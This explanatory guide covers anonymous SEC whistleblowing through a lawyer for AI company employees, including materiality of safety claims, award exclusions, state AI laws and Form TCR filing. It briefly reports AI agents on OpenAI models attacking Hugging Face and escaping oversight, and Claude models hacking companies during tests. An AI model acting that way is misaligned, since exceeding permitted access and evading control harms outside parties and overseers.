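# Anonymous Whistleblowing to the SEC Through a Lawyer, and Its Use by AI Company Staff

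## What it means to report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US agency that enforces the laws on shares, bonds and other investments. Anyone can report a possible breach of those laws to the SEC, and under a 2010 law it pays some of the people who do. People can withhold their names and still be considered for payment if a lawyer files the report for them. The lawyer gives the SEC the information and the lawyer's own contact details, but not the client's name. In 2024, staff of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used this procedure to report the company's nondisclosure agreements (contracts that forbid a person to share a company's information).

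A securities violation is a breach of the federal investment laws or of the rules the SEC makes under them. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists examples including Ponzi schemes, insider trading, price manipulation, bribery of foreign officials, and false or misleading statements about a company. Conduct outside those laws, however harmful, is outside the SEC's jurisdiction, and the agency can at most pass a report of it to another authority. The person reporting does not have to prove a violation. Under the whistleblower rules the SEC adopted in 2011, a report need only describe a "possible" violation, meaning one that has happened, is happening or is about to happen, with a plausible connection to some securities law. The agency rejected proposals from some commenters to admit only reports of "probable" or "likely" violations (SEC, 2011).

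Congress created the whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act. The U.S. Code defines a whistleblower as an individual, or two or more individuals acting jointly, so colleagues can file together but a company or union cannot file. If their information leads to a successful SEC action with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC must pay them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The SEC must also protect the whistleblower's identity. Section 21F forbids employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower for reporting, and a whistleblower who wins a retaliation case gets the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. A separate SEC rule, Rule 21F-17(a), bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible violation to the SEC, for example by threatening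 to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Only the SEC can bring a case under that rule, which applies to more than employers and their employees, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* page.

The award gets most of the attention, but few people who report receive one. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen, and paid awards to 48 people. That is roughly one recipient for every 560 tips, though the comparison is loose because awards go to people who reported in earlier years. The following year was better, with 65 individual awards worth more than $158 million in total, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). But an award requires an enforcement action, and there are fewer of those. The SEC brought 348 in fiscal 2026, with about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, according to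 *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. Someone deciding whether to report would do well to value the secrecy and the protection from retaliation for their own sake, and to treat the money as a bonus.

### Anonymous and confidential

An anonymous report to the SEC is different from a confidential one, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A report is confidential when the SEC knows who made it and must, with exceptions, keep the name secret. It is anonymous when the SEC does not know the name. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024) describes an anonymous submission as one made without giving "your identity or contact information". Everyone who files under the whistleblower programme gets confidentiality, but a whistleblower who wants anonymity has to choose and arrange it.

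The SEC's duty of confidentiality covers more than a whistleblower's name. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC and its staff may not disclose information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". This can include a memo that only one person received, even if no name appears on it. The main limits are that the SEC may have to give such information to a defendant once it brings a public case, and that it may share it with other authorities.

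Those limits are why a whistleblower would want anonymity as well as confidentiality. The SEC cannot disclose a name it does not have, whether in a court filing, in a file it sends to prosecutors or through a clerk's mistake. All the limits on confidentiality apply to the information in the tip, just as they would if the name were attached.

Anonymity also tends to be temporary. A whistleblower who wants to collect an award must disclose their identity to the SEC, directly or through the lawyer, before it pays, and in one situation (described below) the SEC can ask for the name much earlier. It is hard to establish how many people report anonymously. The National Law Review, citing the SEC's 2016 annual report, says that almost 25% of award recipients had done so. That figure is a decade old and covers only people who won awards, so it doesn't measure the share of all tips that are anonymous.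 It does show that people who first reported anonymously could still receive awards.

### The agency, the employer and the public

A whistleblower may want to hide their identity from the SEC, their employer and the public. Reporting through a lawyer hides it from the SEC, which writes to the lawyer and has only the lawyer's name on file unless it invokes its right to ask for more. Attorney-client privilege protects the conversations between whistleblower and lawyer, which means a court will not normally force either of them to reveal what they told each other to get or give legal advice.

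Most people with a job to lose, though, fear their employer more than the SEC, and a lawyer can do much less to hide their identity from the employer. The employer may learn of the investigation when the SEC requests documents or interviews staff. SEC staff can use what the whistleblower told them when they investigate, and the employer can start to infer the source from their questions. The duty of confidentiality in Section 21F applies to the SEC and the authorities with which it shares its material, not to the employer, and nothing in that provision stops a manager from guessing who made the report. Whether the guess is right will depend on what the report contained, how the SEC used it, how many people could have known the facts, and what the whistleblower said and did at work beforehand.

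Keeping a whistleblower's identity from the public is usually easier. The SEC does not release whistleblowers' identities under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It investigates in private and generally will not comment on whether an investigation exists. The National Law Review notes that when the SEC pays an award, it often publishes nothing about the recipient or the case. If a name does become public, it is more likely to come out through the employer, a lawsuit, a journalist or the whistleblower's own decision to speak than through the SEC.

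A person can therefore have one of the three kinds of secrecy without another. Someone who gives the SEC their full name may never come under suspicion at work, while a manager may easily guess the identity of someone who reported anonymously.

### Why there has to be a lawyer

Under the U.S. Code, a person who anonymously claims an award "shall be represented by counsel" if they also submitted the information anonymously. This requirement applies only to people claiming an award, so someone who doesn't want one can send the SEC an unsigned tip without a lawyer.

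Congress did not explain in the text of the section why anonymous whistleblowers must have a lawyer, but the SEC (2010) gave two reasons when it proposed its rules: a lawyer would help to prevent fraudulent submissions, and would make it easier for the whistleblower and the agency's staff to communicate. To help prevent fraud, the lawyer would check the client's government-issued identification, certify to the SEC that they had done so, and keep an original form signed by the client under penalty of perjury. The SEC would not know the whistleblower's identity, but it would know that a real person had sworn to the form's contents and that a licensed lawyer could identify them. The SEC reminded lawyers that representing a whistleblower counts as practising before the agency, which can discipline them for misconduct. It also expected clients to benefit from early advice on whether they were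 eligible for an award. It asked the public whether another process could assure it that a whistleblower was legitimate.

The SEC received more than 240 comment letters and some 1,300 form letters, but few dealt with confidentiality. Commenters who discussed anonymous filing disagreed. One thought that allowing anonymity at all could encourage false or overstated claims. Two thought the lawyer's certificate was too weak and wanted lawyers to certify that the client could show "particularized facts suggesting a reasonable probability" of a violation. Another thought it was too strong because it made lawyers answer for a client's fraud that they might know nothing about.

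The SEC kept the certificate but changed it slightly in the lawyers' favor. Lawyers would certify that the form was true, correct and complete to the best of their "knowledge, information and belief", and the agency said it would not hold accountable a lawyer who believed this in good faith. It rejected the "reasonable probability" standard because lawyers already owed the agency ethical duties. It also rejected a proposal to have outside professionals vouch for every tip from a person seeking an award, anonymous or not, because this would add to the cost of reporting.

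One commenter argued that the SEC has no power to compel a lawyer to reveal an anonymous client. In its reply, the SEC did not dispute this but made consent a condition of filing. The client must agree in advance, and irrevocably, that the lawyer will hand over the signed form within seven calendar days if the SEC requests it out of concern that the client knowingly lied. The SEC reasoned that a declaration under penalty of perjury does little good if nobody can find the person who made it. That seems right, but it means that the client's identity stays secret from the SEC only while the SEC has no such concern. The same commenter wanted the SEC to warn known whistleblowers before any disclosure that might identify them, so that they could ask a court for a protective order. The SEC declined because Congress had expressly authorised certain disclosures without attaching that condition.

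Several commenters also wanted the SEC to ban contingency fees, under which the lawyer takes a share of any award and nothing if there is none. They worried that lawyers would sign up many clients and file weak claims in the hope that one would pay. Most commenters who addressed fees opposed any rule on them, some because they thought it would make it nearly impossible for corporate whistleblowers to find a lawyer. The SEC left fees to state bar authorities and private contract. The issue matters more for anonymous whistleblowers because a person who cannot find or afford a lawyer can still file and claim an award under their own name, but not anonymously.

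Of the two reasons for the requirement, communication looks stronger than deterrence. The SEC called the certificate "sufficient to deter false or meritless submissions", but offered no data to support this prediction. The requirement can deter people who would invent or inflate a claim for the money, a temptation that awards create, but not a malicious tipster who doesn't care about an award, because that person doesn't need a lawyer. The case for communication is that an investigator who has a question about an unsigned letter with no return address can't ask the writer. With a lawyer in the middle, the investigator can ask, and the whistleblower can answer without being identified.

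The SEC amended the filing rule in 2020, effective 7 December, so the 2011 release is a guide to the reasons for the procedure but not to its current steps.

### When only a few people knew

In 2011, the SEC recognized that a whistleblower's own evidence might identify them, so it added an optional question to Form TCR, the form for a tip, complaint or referral. The question lets whistleblowers point out any document or detail that could reveal who they are, and explain why. The answer helps investigators decide what to show to third parties. It helps less when the subject of the investigation could itself identify the whistleblower, because the SEC can hardly investigate a decision without asking about it.

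The SEC says a tip is more likely to reach investigators if it is specific, for instance if it names the individuals involved, gives examples of particular transactions or points to non-public documents. But the more specific the tip, the fewer people could have written it. The anonymity set is everyone who, from what the employer can see, could have been the source. If the SEC asks an AI company about a contract that every employee signed, the anonymity set is the whole staff, so the question doesn't help the company identify the source. If it instead asks about a safety test whose results the company misdescribed to investors, and only five people saw those results, each of the five has a one in five chance of being the source, even before anyone recalls who objected at the time.

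The lawyer has done the same job in both cases, and the SEC doesn't know the whistleblower's name in either. But this may do little to protect the person in the group of five, because the employer has only five people to consider.

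## Deciding whether a concern at an AI company is one for the SEC

A tip to the SEC has to concern a possible violation of federal securities law, and none of the violations that the SEC asks people to report depends on whether a product is safe. An employee may know that a model can help someone make a weapon, but the SEC can't act on that unless the company also broke a securities law, usually by deceiving investors.

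### When a false statement about safety is securities fraud

Securities fraud generally requires a false or misleading statement about something material, made in connection with the offer or sale of shares or other investments. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and extended it to securities fraud in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). For an event that may never happen, such as an accident or a ban, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company.

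Suppose a failed safety test means a 5% chance that a company will have to withdraw a product, at a cost of $10 billion. The expected loss is $500 million. Any investor in a $1 billion start-up would want to know about that, because it is half the company's value. Investors in a $1.25 trillion company might not care about a loss of that size, which is 0.04% of its value. They might still care about the failed test if the company wins customers by promising safety, or if the failure would delay its main product or put it in breach of a state law. A specific statement about safety also matters more than a vague one. "We take safety seriously" gives an investor little to rely on, while "the model passed our test for help with cyberattacks" is a factual claim that someone can check.

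The whistleblower doesn't have to know that an executive lied on purpose. Some fraud provisions require intent or recklessness, but under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act the SEC only has to show negligence. The SEC used that provision in August 2026 against GenesisAI, a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. The company settled charges that it had misrepresented its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). In its complaint, the SEC (2026) also alleged that GenesisAI had told prospective investors it had partnerships when it had signed only non-binding memoranda.

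GenesisAI was not a large listed company, and the fraud rules apply even to private companies, whose shares the public can't trade on an exchange. A private company may not deceive anyone it sells shares to, including venture capital funds. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites the SEC's 2018 complaint over Theranos, the blood-testing company, which never listed its shares. It also cites the SEC's settled case against the vehicle maker Nikola, whose founder misled investors through tweets, media appearances and a video of a prototype that seemed to drive but was rolling downhill. The Nikola case matters for AI companies because they make many of their safety claims in blog posts and interviews. Such claims can mislead investors even if they never appear in a document addressed to investors.

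It is less certain that the SEC would want to bring a case about safety. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). He said the main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information". PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) links the scrutiny to worries about infrastructure spending and circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. The SEC also has a cyber and emerging technologies unit that checks whether companies describe their AI accurately, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, found that regulators were still giving priority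 to AI-related conduct even as SEC enforcement fell overall.

The SEC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned money, customers or exaggerated technology. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false or misleading claims about their own use of AI, according to EconoTimes. A false claim about a safety test would fall under the same law but would be unfamiliar to many investigators, so the tip should explain why an investor would have cared.

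### A failed test, an exit contract and an undisclosed danger

Suppose an AI company that is raising money tells investors its new model passed a test for dangerous cyber abilities, but the evaluation team's records show that the model failed. This is a matter for the SEC because the statement is specific and false, the company made it to sell shares, and an investor could well think it important. A useful tip would quote the statement, say when and to whom the company made it, and give the date and result of the test.

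One person rarely has all of this evidence. The evaluation team knows the result but may never see the presentation to investors, while the finance team has the presentation but may never hear about the test. Since the SEC accepts reports of possible violations, someone with half the evidence can still file if they have good reason to believe the other half. Two colleagues can also file jointly, though each must then trust the other to keep it secret.

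A lawsuit against Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, shows how such facts can arise and why they may be less clear than in the imagined case. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, says he presented a safety plan to two potential investors and that the company "gutted" it after the funding round closed, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning*. He also says the company fired him days after he complained that a robot could cause serious injury. Figure AI told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false, as KMJournal reports. Even if Gruendel's account is accurate, whether the company misled investors depends largely on what it intended when it showed them the plan. The original statement may have been true if the company meant to follow the plan and later changed its mind, but it was misleading if the company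 had already decided to drop the plan. Evidence from before the round closed would help a whistleblower with similar facts show what the company intended.

An exit contract can be a matter for the SEC even if the company told investors nothing false. For example, a contract that requires departing staff to get the company's consent before they speak to regulators obstructs reports to the SEC, which Rule 21F-17(a) forbids. The contract itself is most of the evidence. In 2024, OpenAI staff asked the SEC to investigate agreements that they said discouraged employees and investors from raising concerns with regulators, according to AP. Someone whose safety concern is outside the SEC's powers may therefore still be able to report their contract. A ban on talking to journalists would be a weaker basis for a tip, because the rule protects communication with the SEC, not the press.

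Now suppose that the company discovers in testing that its model can plan a serious cyberattack and says nothing to investors about it. The SEC normally has no case. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements. There is also no broad federal requirement that AI developers disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026).

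This silence can violate securities law in two ways. The company may have a legal duty to disclose, though that duty applies mostly to companies listed on a stock exchange. Or it may have told a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. For example, if the company tells investors that its models "could one day" assist in cyberattacks when it knows that one already can, the warning itself may be misleading.

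A safety concern at an AI company can become one for the SEC if the company deceived investors about it. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and California has since sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. California sued under its own laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it can win without showing that investors were deceived, which the SEC would have to show. An employee who knew that OpenAI had given investors the same assurance, and that it was false, would have something to report to the SEC as well.

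### What a stock market listing changes

Several large AI developers are now listed or part of listed companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed publicly for a listing on October 26, 2026, and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, went public in June.

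OpenAI remains private. It confidentially filed preliminary IPO paperwork with the SEC in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is seeking up to $20 billion from investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The fraud rules already apply to what OpenAI tells those investors about safety, although it doesn't yet have a listed company's reporting duties.

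According to the SEC's summary of the Securities Exchange Act in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), a listed company must file annual and other reports containing the information the SEC prescribes, and it can break the rules by omitting material information as well as by misstating it. The reports must describe the main risks to the business. Once listed, a company may therefore have to disclose a dangerous capability that it could have kept to itself while private, if the capability is serious enough to affect its prospects, though it does not have to publish every alarming test result.

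A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact, as Merken and Scarcella explain. OpenAI was private when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the rule did not apply to it. Anthropic has reported that some Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. If something similar happened there now, Anthropic would have to consider whether investors needed to know. An employee who knew that the company had judged the incident material and then missed the deadline would have a strong tip.

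A listing also helps with the problem of the divided evidence, because it makes the company's statements to investors public. A safety engineer who never sees a presentation to venture capitalists can read the annual report and compare it with what happened in the lab. State laws are adding more documents to compare. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies that people may compare every transparency report and incident disclosure those laws require with what the company tells investors. A whistleblower can use the same documents to look for discrepancies.

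Materiality may be harder to show when an AI developer is part of a larger company. For xAI, the relevant investors are SpaceX's, who also own a rocket business, so a flaw in Grok has to matter to SpaceX as a whole. The same applies to Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money elsewhere. Anthropic does little besides AI, so a serious safety problem with its models would more likely matter to its shareholders.

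No SEC tip by staff of an AI developer seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Tips may still have been made, since the SEC keeps them secret and a whistleblower who wants anonymity has no reason to announce one. The disputes that did become public were mostly employment disputes. Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in California for retaliation and wrongful discharge under state law three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He claims that a supervisor rejected his calls for safety mechanisms and fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Kim's reported complaints were about danger and unlawful acts that might follow from it. For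 the SEC to have a role, there would have to be a further fact, such as a false account of xAI's testing in SpaceX's offering documents.

### Who normally cannot collect an award

Some people can't expect an award even if they have the right evidence. To qualify, information must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC's rules (Federal Register, 2011) exclude what certain people learn through their positions. The SEC did not want awards to tempt the people who run a company's internal controls to bypass those controls.

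Officers and directors normally cannot use allegations that someone else reported to them, or what they learned through the company's procedures for handling possible violations, but they can use misconduct they saw themselves. Employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit normally cannot use what they learned through that work, and neither can outside firms hired for compliance, audit or an internal investigation. Lawyers normally cannot use privileged communications or what they learned by representing a client, unless the rules on lawyers' conduct permit them to disclose it. Passing the information to a friend doesn't usually help, because the exclusion generally still applies when the friend reports it.

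For officers, directors, compliance staff and auditors inside the company, there are three exceptions:

- They reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- They reasonably believe that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since they gave the information to their supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If they received it in circumstances suggesting that those people already knew, the 120 days run from the day they received it.

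An internal auditor who tells the chief legal officer about a false statement on March 1 can therefore file on June 29 and remain eligible. These exceptions do not remove the separate exclusion for lawyers. The exception for preventing injury concerns harm to money or property, so a belief that a model will hurt the public is not enough.

The rules were written with accountants and compliance departments in mind and do not mention AI safety staff. A researcher who builds tests of a model's abilities, or attacks it to find weaknesses, is probably outside the exclusion, because studying how a model behaves doesn't look like compliance. The answer is less clear for someone who checks each release against the company's legal obligations, prepares safety reports that a state requires, or investigates complaints from staff. States are turning voluntary safety promises into legal duties, so more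 safety jobs are likely to resemble compliance jobs. A lawyer will want to see the client's job description and ask how they actually spend their time.

The 120-day rule makes it harder to remain anonymous, because the usual way to start the clock is to report internally, which reveals to the employer who is worried. It may be possible to avoid this if senior people already know about the problem. A tester who receives a failed result in an email also addressed to the chief legal officer could argue that the clock started that day, without having objected to anyone.

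The exclusion takes away only the award. An excluded person can still report, and can do so anonymously without a lawyer if they have no prospect of an award.

### Where to take a concern that does not fit

If a danger doesn't involve deceiving investors, the main options for reporting it are in state law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, requires AI companies with revenue above $500 million to disclose how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or aid the development of bioweapons. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to Merken and Scarcella. The law also protects certain employees who report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. They can report a violation of SB 53 or a public danger that reaches its "catastrophic" threshold. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI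 Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give that threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 does not require a lawyer for an anonymous report. Large developers must provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. That anonymity is of limited use to someone whose facts would identify them, because the report goes to their employer.

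Critics think that SB 53 protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds evidence may have to rely on other law. The narrower design has some merit, because risk staff are the people most likely to have reliable evidence, and a high threshold makes it harder to present an ordinary disagreement over a product as a public emergency. An employee who can show that the company broke the law also doesn't have to prove a catastrophic risk. A watchdog group made that sort of allegation in February 2026, accusing OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI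 disputes (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

New York offers the simplest anonymous route. In September 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, the local news site FingerLakes1 reported in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Any worker with inside knowledge can file there without giving a name, and the announcement does not require a lawyer. The office is seeking reports of unsafe practices and possible breaches of state or federal law, including privacy, hacking and fraud laws. From January 1, 2027, it can also enforce the state's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

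A portal that accepts any concern is useful to someone who can't tell which law applies, but the attorney general can act on a report only if the company has broken a law. Someone who files without a name or a lawyer will probably also find it harder to answer follow-up questions, which was one of the SEC's reasons for requiring a lawyer.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover dangers that are not yet illegal, but it is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It would protect AI staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. The amendment would extend to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far. They point out that the federal whistleblower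 law for government workers has used the same standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

An employer might object that the phrase leaves a lot to an individual's judgment, especially when experts disagree about what a model could do. The bill addresses this by requiring the employee's belief to be reasonable, which protects honest mistakes but not baseless alarms. Sayidali and colleagues, by contrast, think that none of the current federal proposals addresses all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet.

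The bill would do little to protect anonymity. It would prohibit retaliation but would not create a procedure for reporting anonymously, with or without a lawyer. Employees would have a remedy if their employer punished them for a report, but those who want the employer never to find out would still have to rely on the agency that received it.

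## Choosing a lawyer and filing the tip

A person can report to the SEC under their own name, anonymously without a lawyer, or anonymously through a lawyer. Filing under one's own name is free. The person fills in the SEC's online form, and investigators can call them with questions. They may hire a lawyer but don't have to. In the SEC's 2016 figures, about half of award recipients had a lawyer when they first filed, according to the National Law Review. The drawback is that the SEC has the person's name and may one day have to disclose it.

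On the online form, the SEC asks whether the person is filing under the whistleblower program. Answering "yes" makes sense even for someone who doesn't want an award. The SEC treats all tips as nonpublic, but it tells people to answer "yes" if they want the stricter protection of Section 21F.

According to the SEC's privacy assessment of its tip system, someone without a lawyer can file anonymously, but only outside the whistleblower program. They give up the award and probably the stricter protection, which matters if a document in the tip could identify them. They also don't have to swear that the tip is true, which makes filing easier but gives investigators less reason to believe it.

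Whistleblowers who file anonymously through a lawyer remain eligible for an award and for whistleblower protection, and investigators can still ask them questions. Filing this way takes longer, and the lawyer often takes a large share of any award. The client also has to sign a document with their name on it, which the SEC can demand in one situation.

| | Own name | Anonymous, no lawyer | Anonymous, with a lawyer |
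|---|---|---|---|
| Does the SEC have the name? | Yes | No | Not at first |
| Is an award possible? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does Section 21F's stricter secrecy apply? | Yes, after a "yes" to the program question | Probably not | Yes |
| Can investigators ask questions? | Yes | Only if the person leaves an address | Yes, through the lawyer |
| What does it cost? | Nothing | Nothing | Often 30% to 40% of any award, plus expenses |

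An employee reporting an exit contract that hundreds of colleagues signed may lose little by filing without a lawyer, because investigators can read the contract themselves. An employee reporting a failed safety test has more to lose by doing so, because investigators will probably need someone to explain the result. For someone who trusts the SEC and fears only their employer, filing under their own name may be enough.

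### What the client and the lawyer must do

The procedure for filing through a lawyer is in paragraph (c) of Rule 21F-9, the SEC's *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024). The client must complete Form TCR, sign it under penalty of perjury, and give it to the lawyer before the lawyer files anything. The SEC explains in its answers to common questions that this signed form must be on paper even if the lawyer files online.

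The lawyer next verifies who the client is. On the SEC's *Form TCR*, the lawyer certifies having done this by looking at a valid, unexpired government document such as a passport or driver's license. The lawyer then reviews the form and submits the information through the online portal, by mail or by fax. With the submission, the lawyer makes four certifications:

1. The lawyer has verified the client's identity.
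2. The lawyer has reviewed the signed form for completeness and accuracy, and the information in it is true, correct and complete to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, information and belief.
3. The lawyer has the client's non-waivable consent to give the SEC the original signed form if the SEC requests it out of concern that the client knowingly and willfully made a false statement or used a false document.
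4. The lawyer agrees to be legally obligated to provide that form within seven calendar days of receiving the request.

"Non-waivable" means the client and the lawyer can't later agree to drop the consent. The lawyer must hand over the form within seven days of a request, including weekends. The SEC doesn't have to prove that the client lied before requesting it, and the rule doesn't provide a way for the client to contest the request.

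An honest mistake is not a ground for a request. A client can reduce the risk of a misunderstanding by separating what they saw from what they heard or inferred. "I read the failed result on May 3" is a different claim from "I believe the finance team told investors that the model had passed", and a form that mixes the two could make an honest client appear to be lying.

The lawyer may have to keep the signed form for years, because the client can't claim an award until the SEC has won its case and published a notice. The SEC's *Online TCR and Form TCR Supporting Statement* (2025) says some forms will need to be kept for more than three years. A client should ask where the lawyer will store the form, who else at the firm can open the file, and who will keep it if the lawyer retires or changes firms.

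### Which fields stay blank

The client signs a complete original of the form, which the lawyer keeps. The version that goes to the SEC leaves out the client's personal details and signature.

| Part of the current form | Lawyer's copy | SEC's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Information About You: name, address, phone, email, occupation, preferred method of communication | Complete | Blank |
| Attorney's Information | Complete | Complete |
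| The company, the complaint and the eligibility questions | Complete | Complete |
| Whistleblower's Declaration: printed name, signature, date | Client's name and signature | Blank |
| Counsel Certification | Lawyer's signature | Lawyer's signature |

The form's instructions can be confusing because they direct anonymous filers to "Sections B and G", but the current form has no lettered sections. An older guide, Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program*, lists what the letters referred to: A was the whistleblower's details, B the lawyer's details, F the whistleblower's declaration and G the lawyer's certification.

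Several of the remaining fields can identify a person almost as well as a name. Question 5 covers whether the whistleblower works or worked for the company, and whether, how and when they reported the problem internally. Question 10 covers how they got the information, and from whom. If a client writes that they complained to the chief legal officer on May 3, anyone at the company who sees the form will know who they are. But the SEC warns that leaving information out may affect how it evaluates the tip. Deciding how to word these answers is one of the main jobs a client pays a lawyer to do.

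The SEC designed the form for conventional financial misconduct, so a tip about an AI company may not fit its categories neatly. A false safety claim in a press release or an offering document belongs under "Corporate disclosure/reporting/other issuer matter". The form has no category for a contract that obstructs reports to the SEC. The lawyer can choose "Other" and name Rule 21F-17(a), so that whoever sorts the tip doesn't mistake it for an ordinary employment dispute.

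Question 9 is for evidence, including documents that the whistleblower doesn't have but knows where to find. Telling investigators where a test record is may be safer than copying it. Zuckerman Law cites a ruling in *Erhart v. BofI Holding* that a confidentiality agreement doesn't stop a whistleblower from taking an appropriate amount of material to report fraud. The employee should select documents carefully, taking only those that relate specifically to the violation and that they could open in the ordinary course of the job. The judge warned that "vast and indiscriminate" copying might not be protected. The firm also advises against sending the SEC the company's privileged exchanges with its lawyers. If a document might be privileged, the whistleblower's lawyer can alert the SEC so that a separate team screens it before investigators read it.

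For most people, the portal is a better way to file than paper, because it returns a submission number at once, while the SEC doesn't acknowledge paper forms. A lawyer who files on paper should use the mailing address on the SEC's website. The form still has an address in Washington, but the website lists one in Chantilly, Virginia, for tips until further notice. The SEC asks people to file by only one method, because duplicates cause delay.

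Colleagues who file jointly online must each make a separate submission, and the SEC instructs each of them to name the other. The instructions don't cover joint filers who are both anonymous. Their lawyer could link the two submissions by number instead of by name, but should first ask the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower whether it will accept that.

### The 30-day deadline

A person who contacts the SEC informally can lose an award because they don't know they have to file a form. Under Rule 21F-9(e), they must file Form TCR or its online equivalent, with the sworn declaration, within 30 days of first giving the SEC the information.

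If an engineer emails an SEC investigator about a false safety claim on March 1 and hires a lawyer on April 10, she has already missed the March 31 deadline for filing the proper form. Sending the same information again on that form doesn't restore her eligibility for an award.

She may still qualify for a waiver, which the SEC must grant if she meets two conditions. She must file properly within 30 days of learning about the requirement or of hiring the lawyer, whichever came first. The SEC assumes that a client knows the rule from the day she hires a lawyer, so her deadline is May 10 at the latest. If she had read about the rule on March 20, her deadline would be April 19. If she had read about it on March 5, her deadline would have been April 4, before she hired the lawyer.

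The other condition is that the SEC can "readily" put together a record that "unambiguously" shows she would otherwise qualify. A dated email describing the false statement would help her, but a phone call that nobody wrote down could leave the SEC unsure what she said and when.

Whistleblower lawyers opposed an earlier draft of this rule. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto argued in its *Third Supplemental Comment* (2019) that people would delay urgent reports until they had hired a lawyer and completed a form. It cited a couple who had helped the tax authorities in a case that brought in $74 million, without knowing that rewards existed. The tax authorities rejected the couple's claim for a reward because they filed the form late, but the US Tax Court held in 2015 that lateness alone could not bar the claim.

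The SEC partly accommodated its critics. Zuckerman Law quotes the agency's 2020 explanation, which says it added the 30-day grace period and made the waiver automatic for those who meet the conditions. The SEC kept the form because it records what a person reported and when, and because it alerts staff that the stricter secrecy applies. The second reason should matter to anyone who wants to stay hidden, even if they don't care about the money, because an investigator who receives an ordinary email may not know how carefully to guard it.

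The change addresses cases like that of the couple who didn't know about the program, but does little for someone who knows the rule and can't find a lawyer in time. Anonymous whistleblowers are especially likely to have this problem, since they have 30 days to find a lawyer, show identification and complete a sworn form. Unless investors are losing money every day, it is safer to have a lawyer ready before contacting the SEC.

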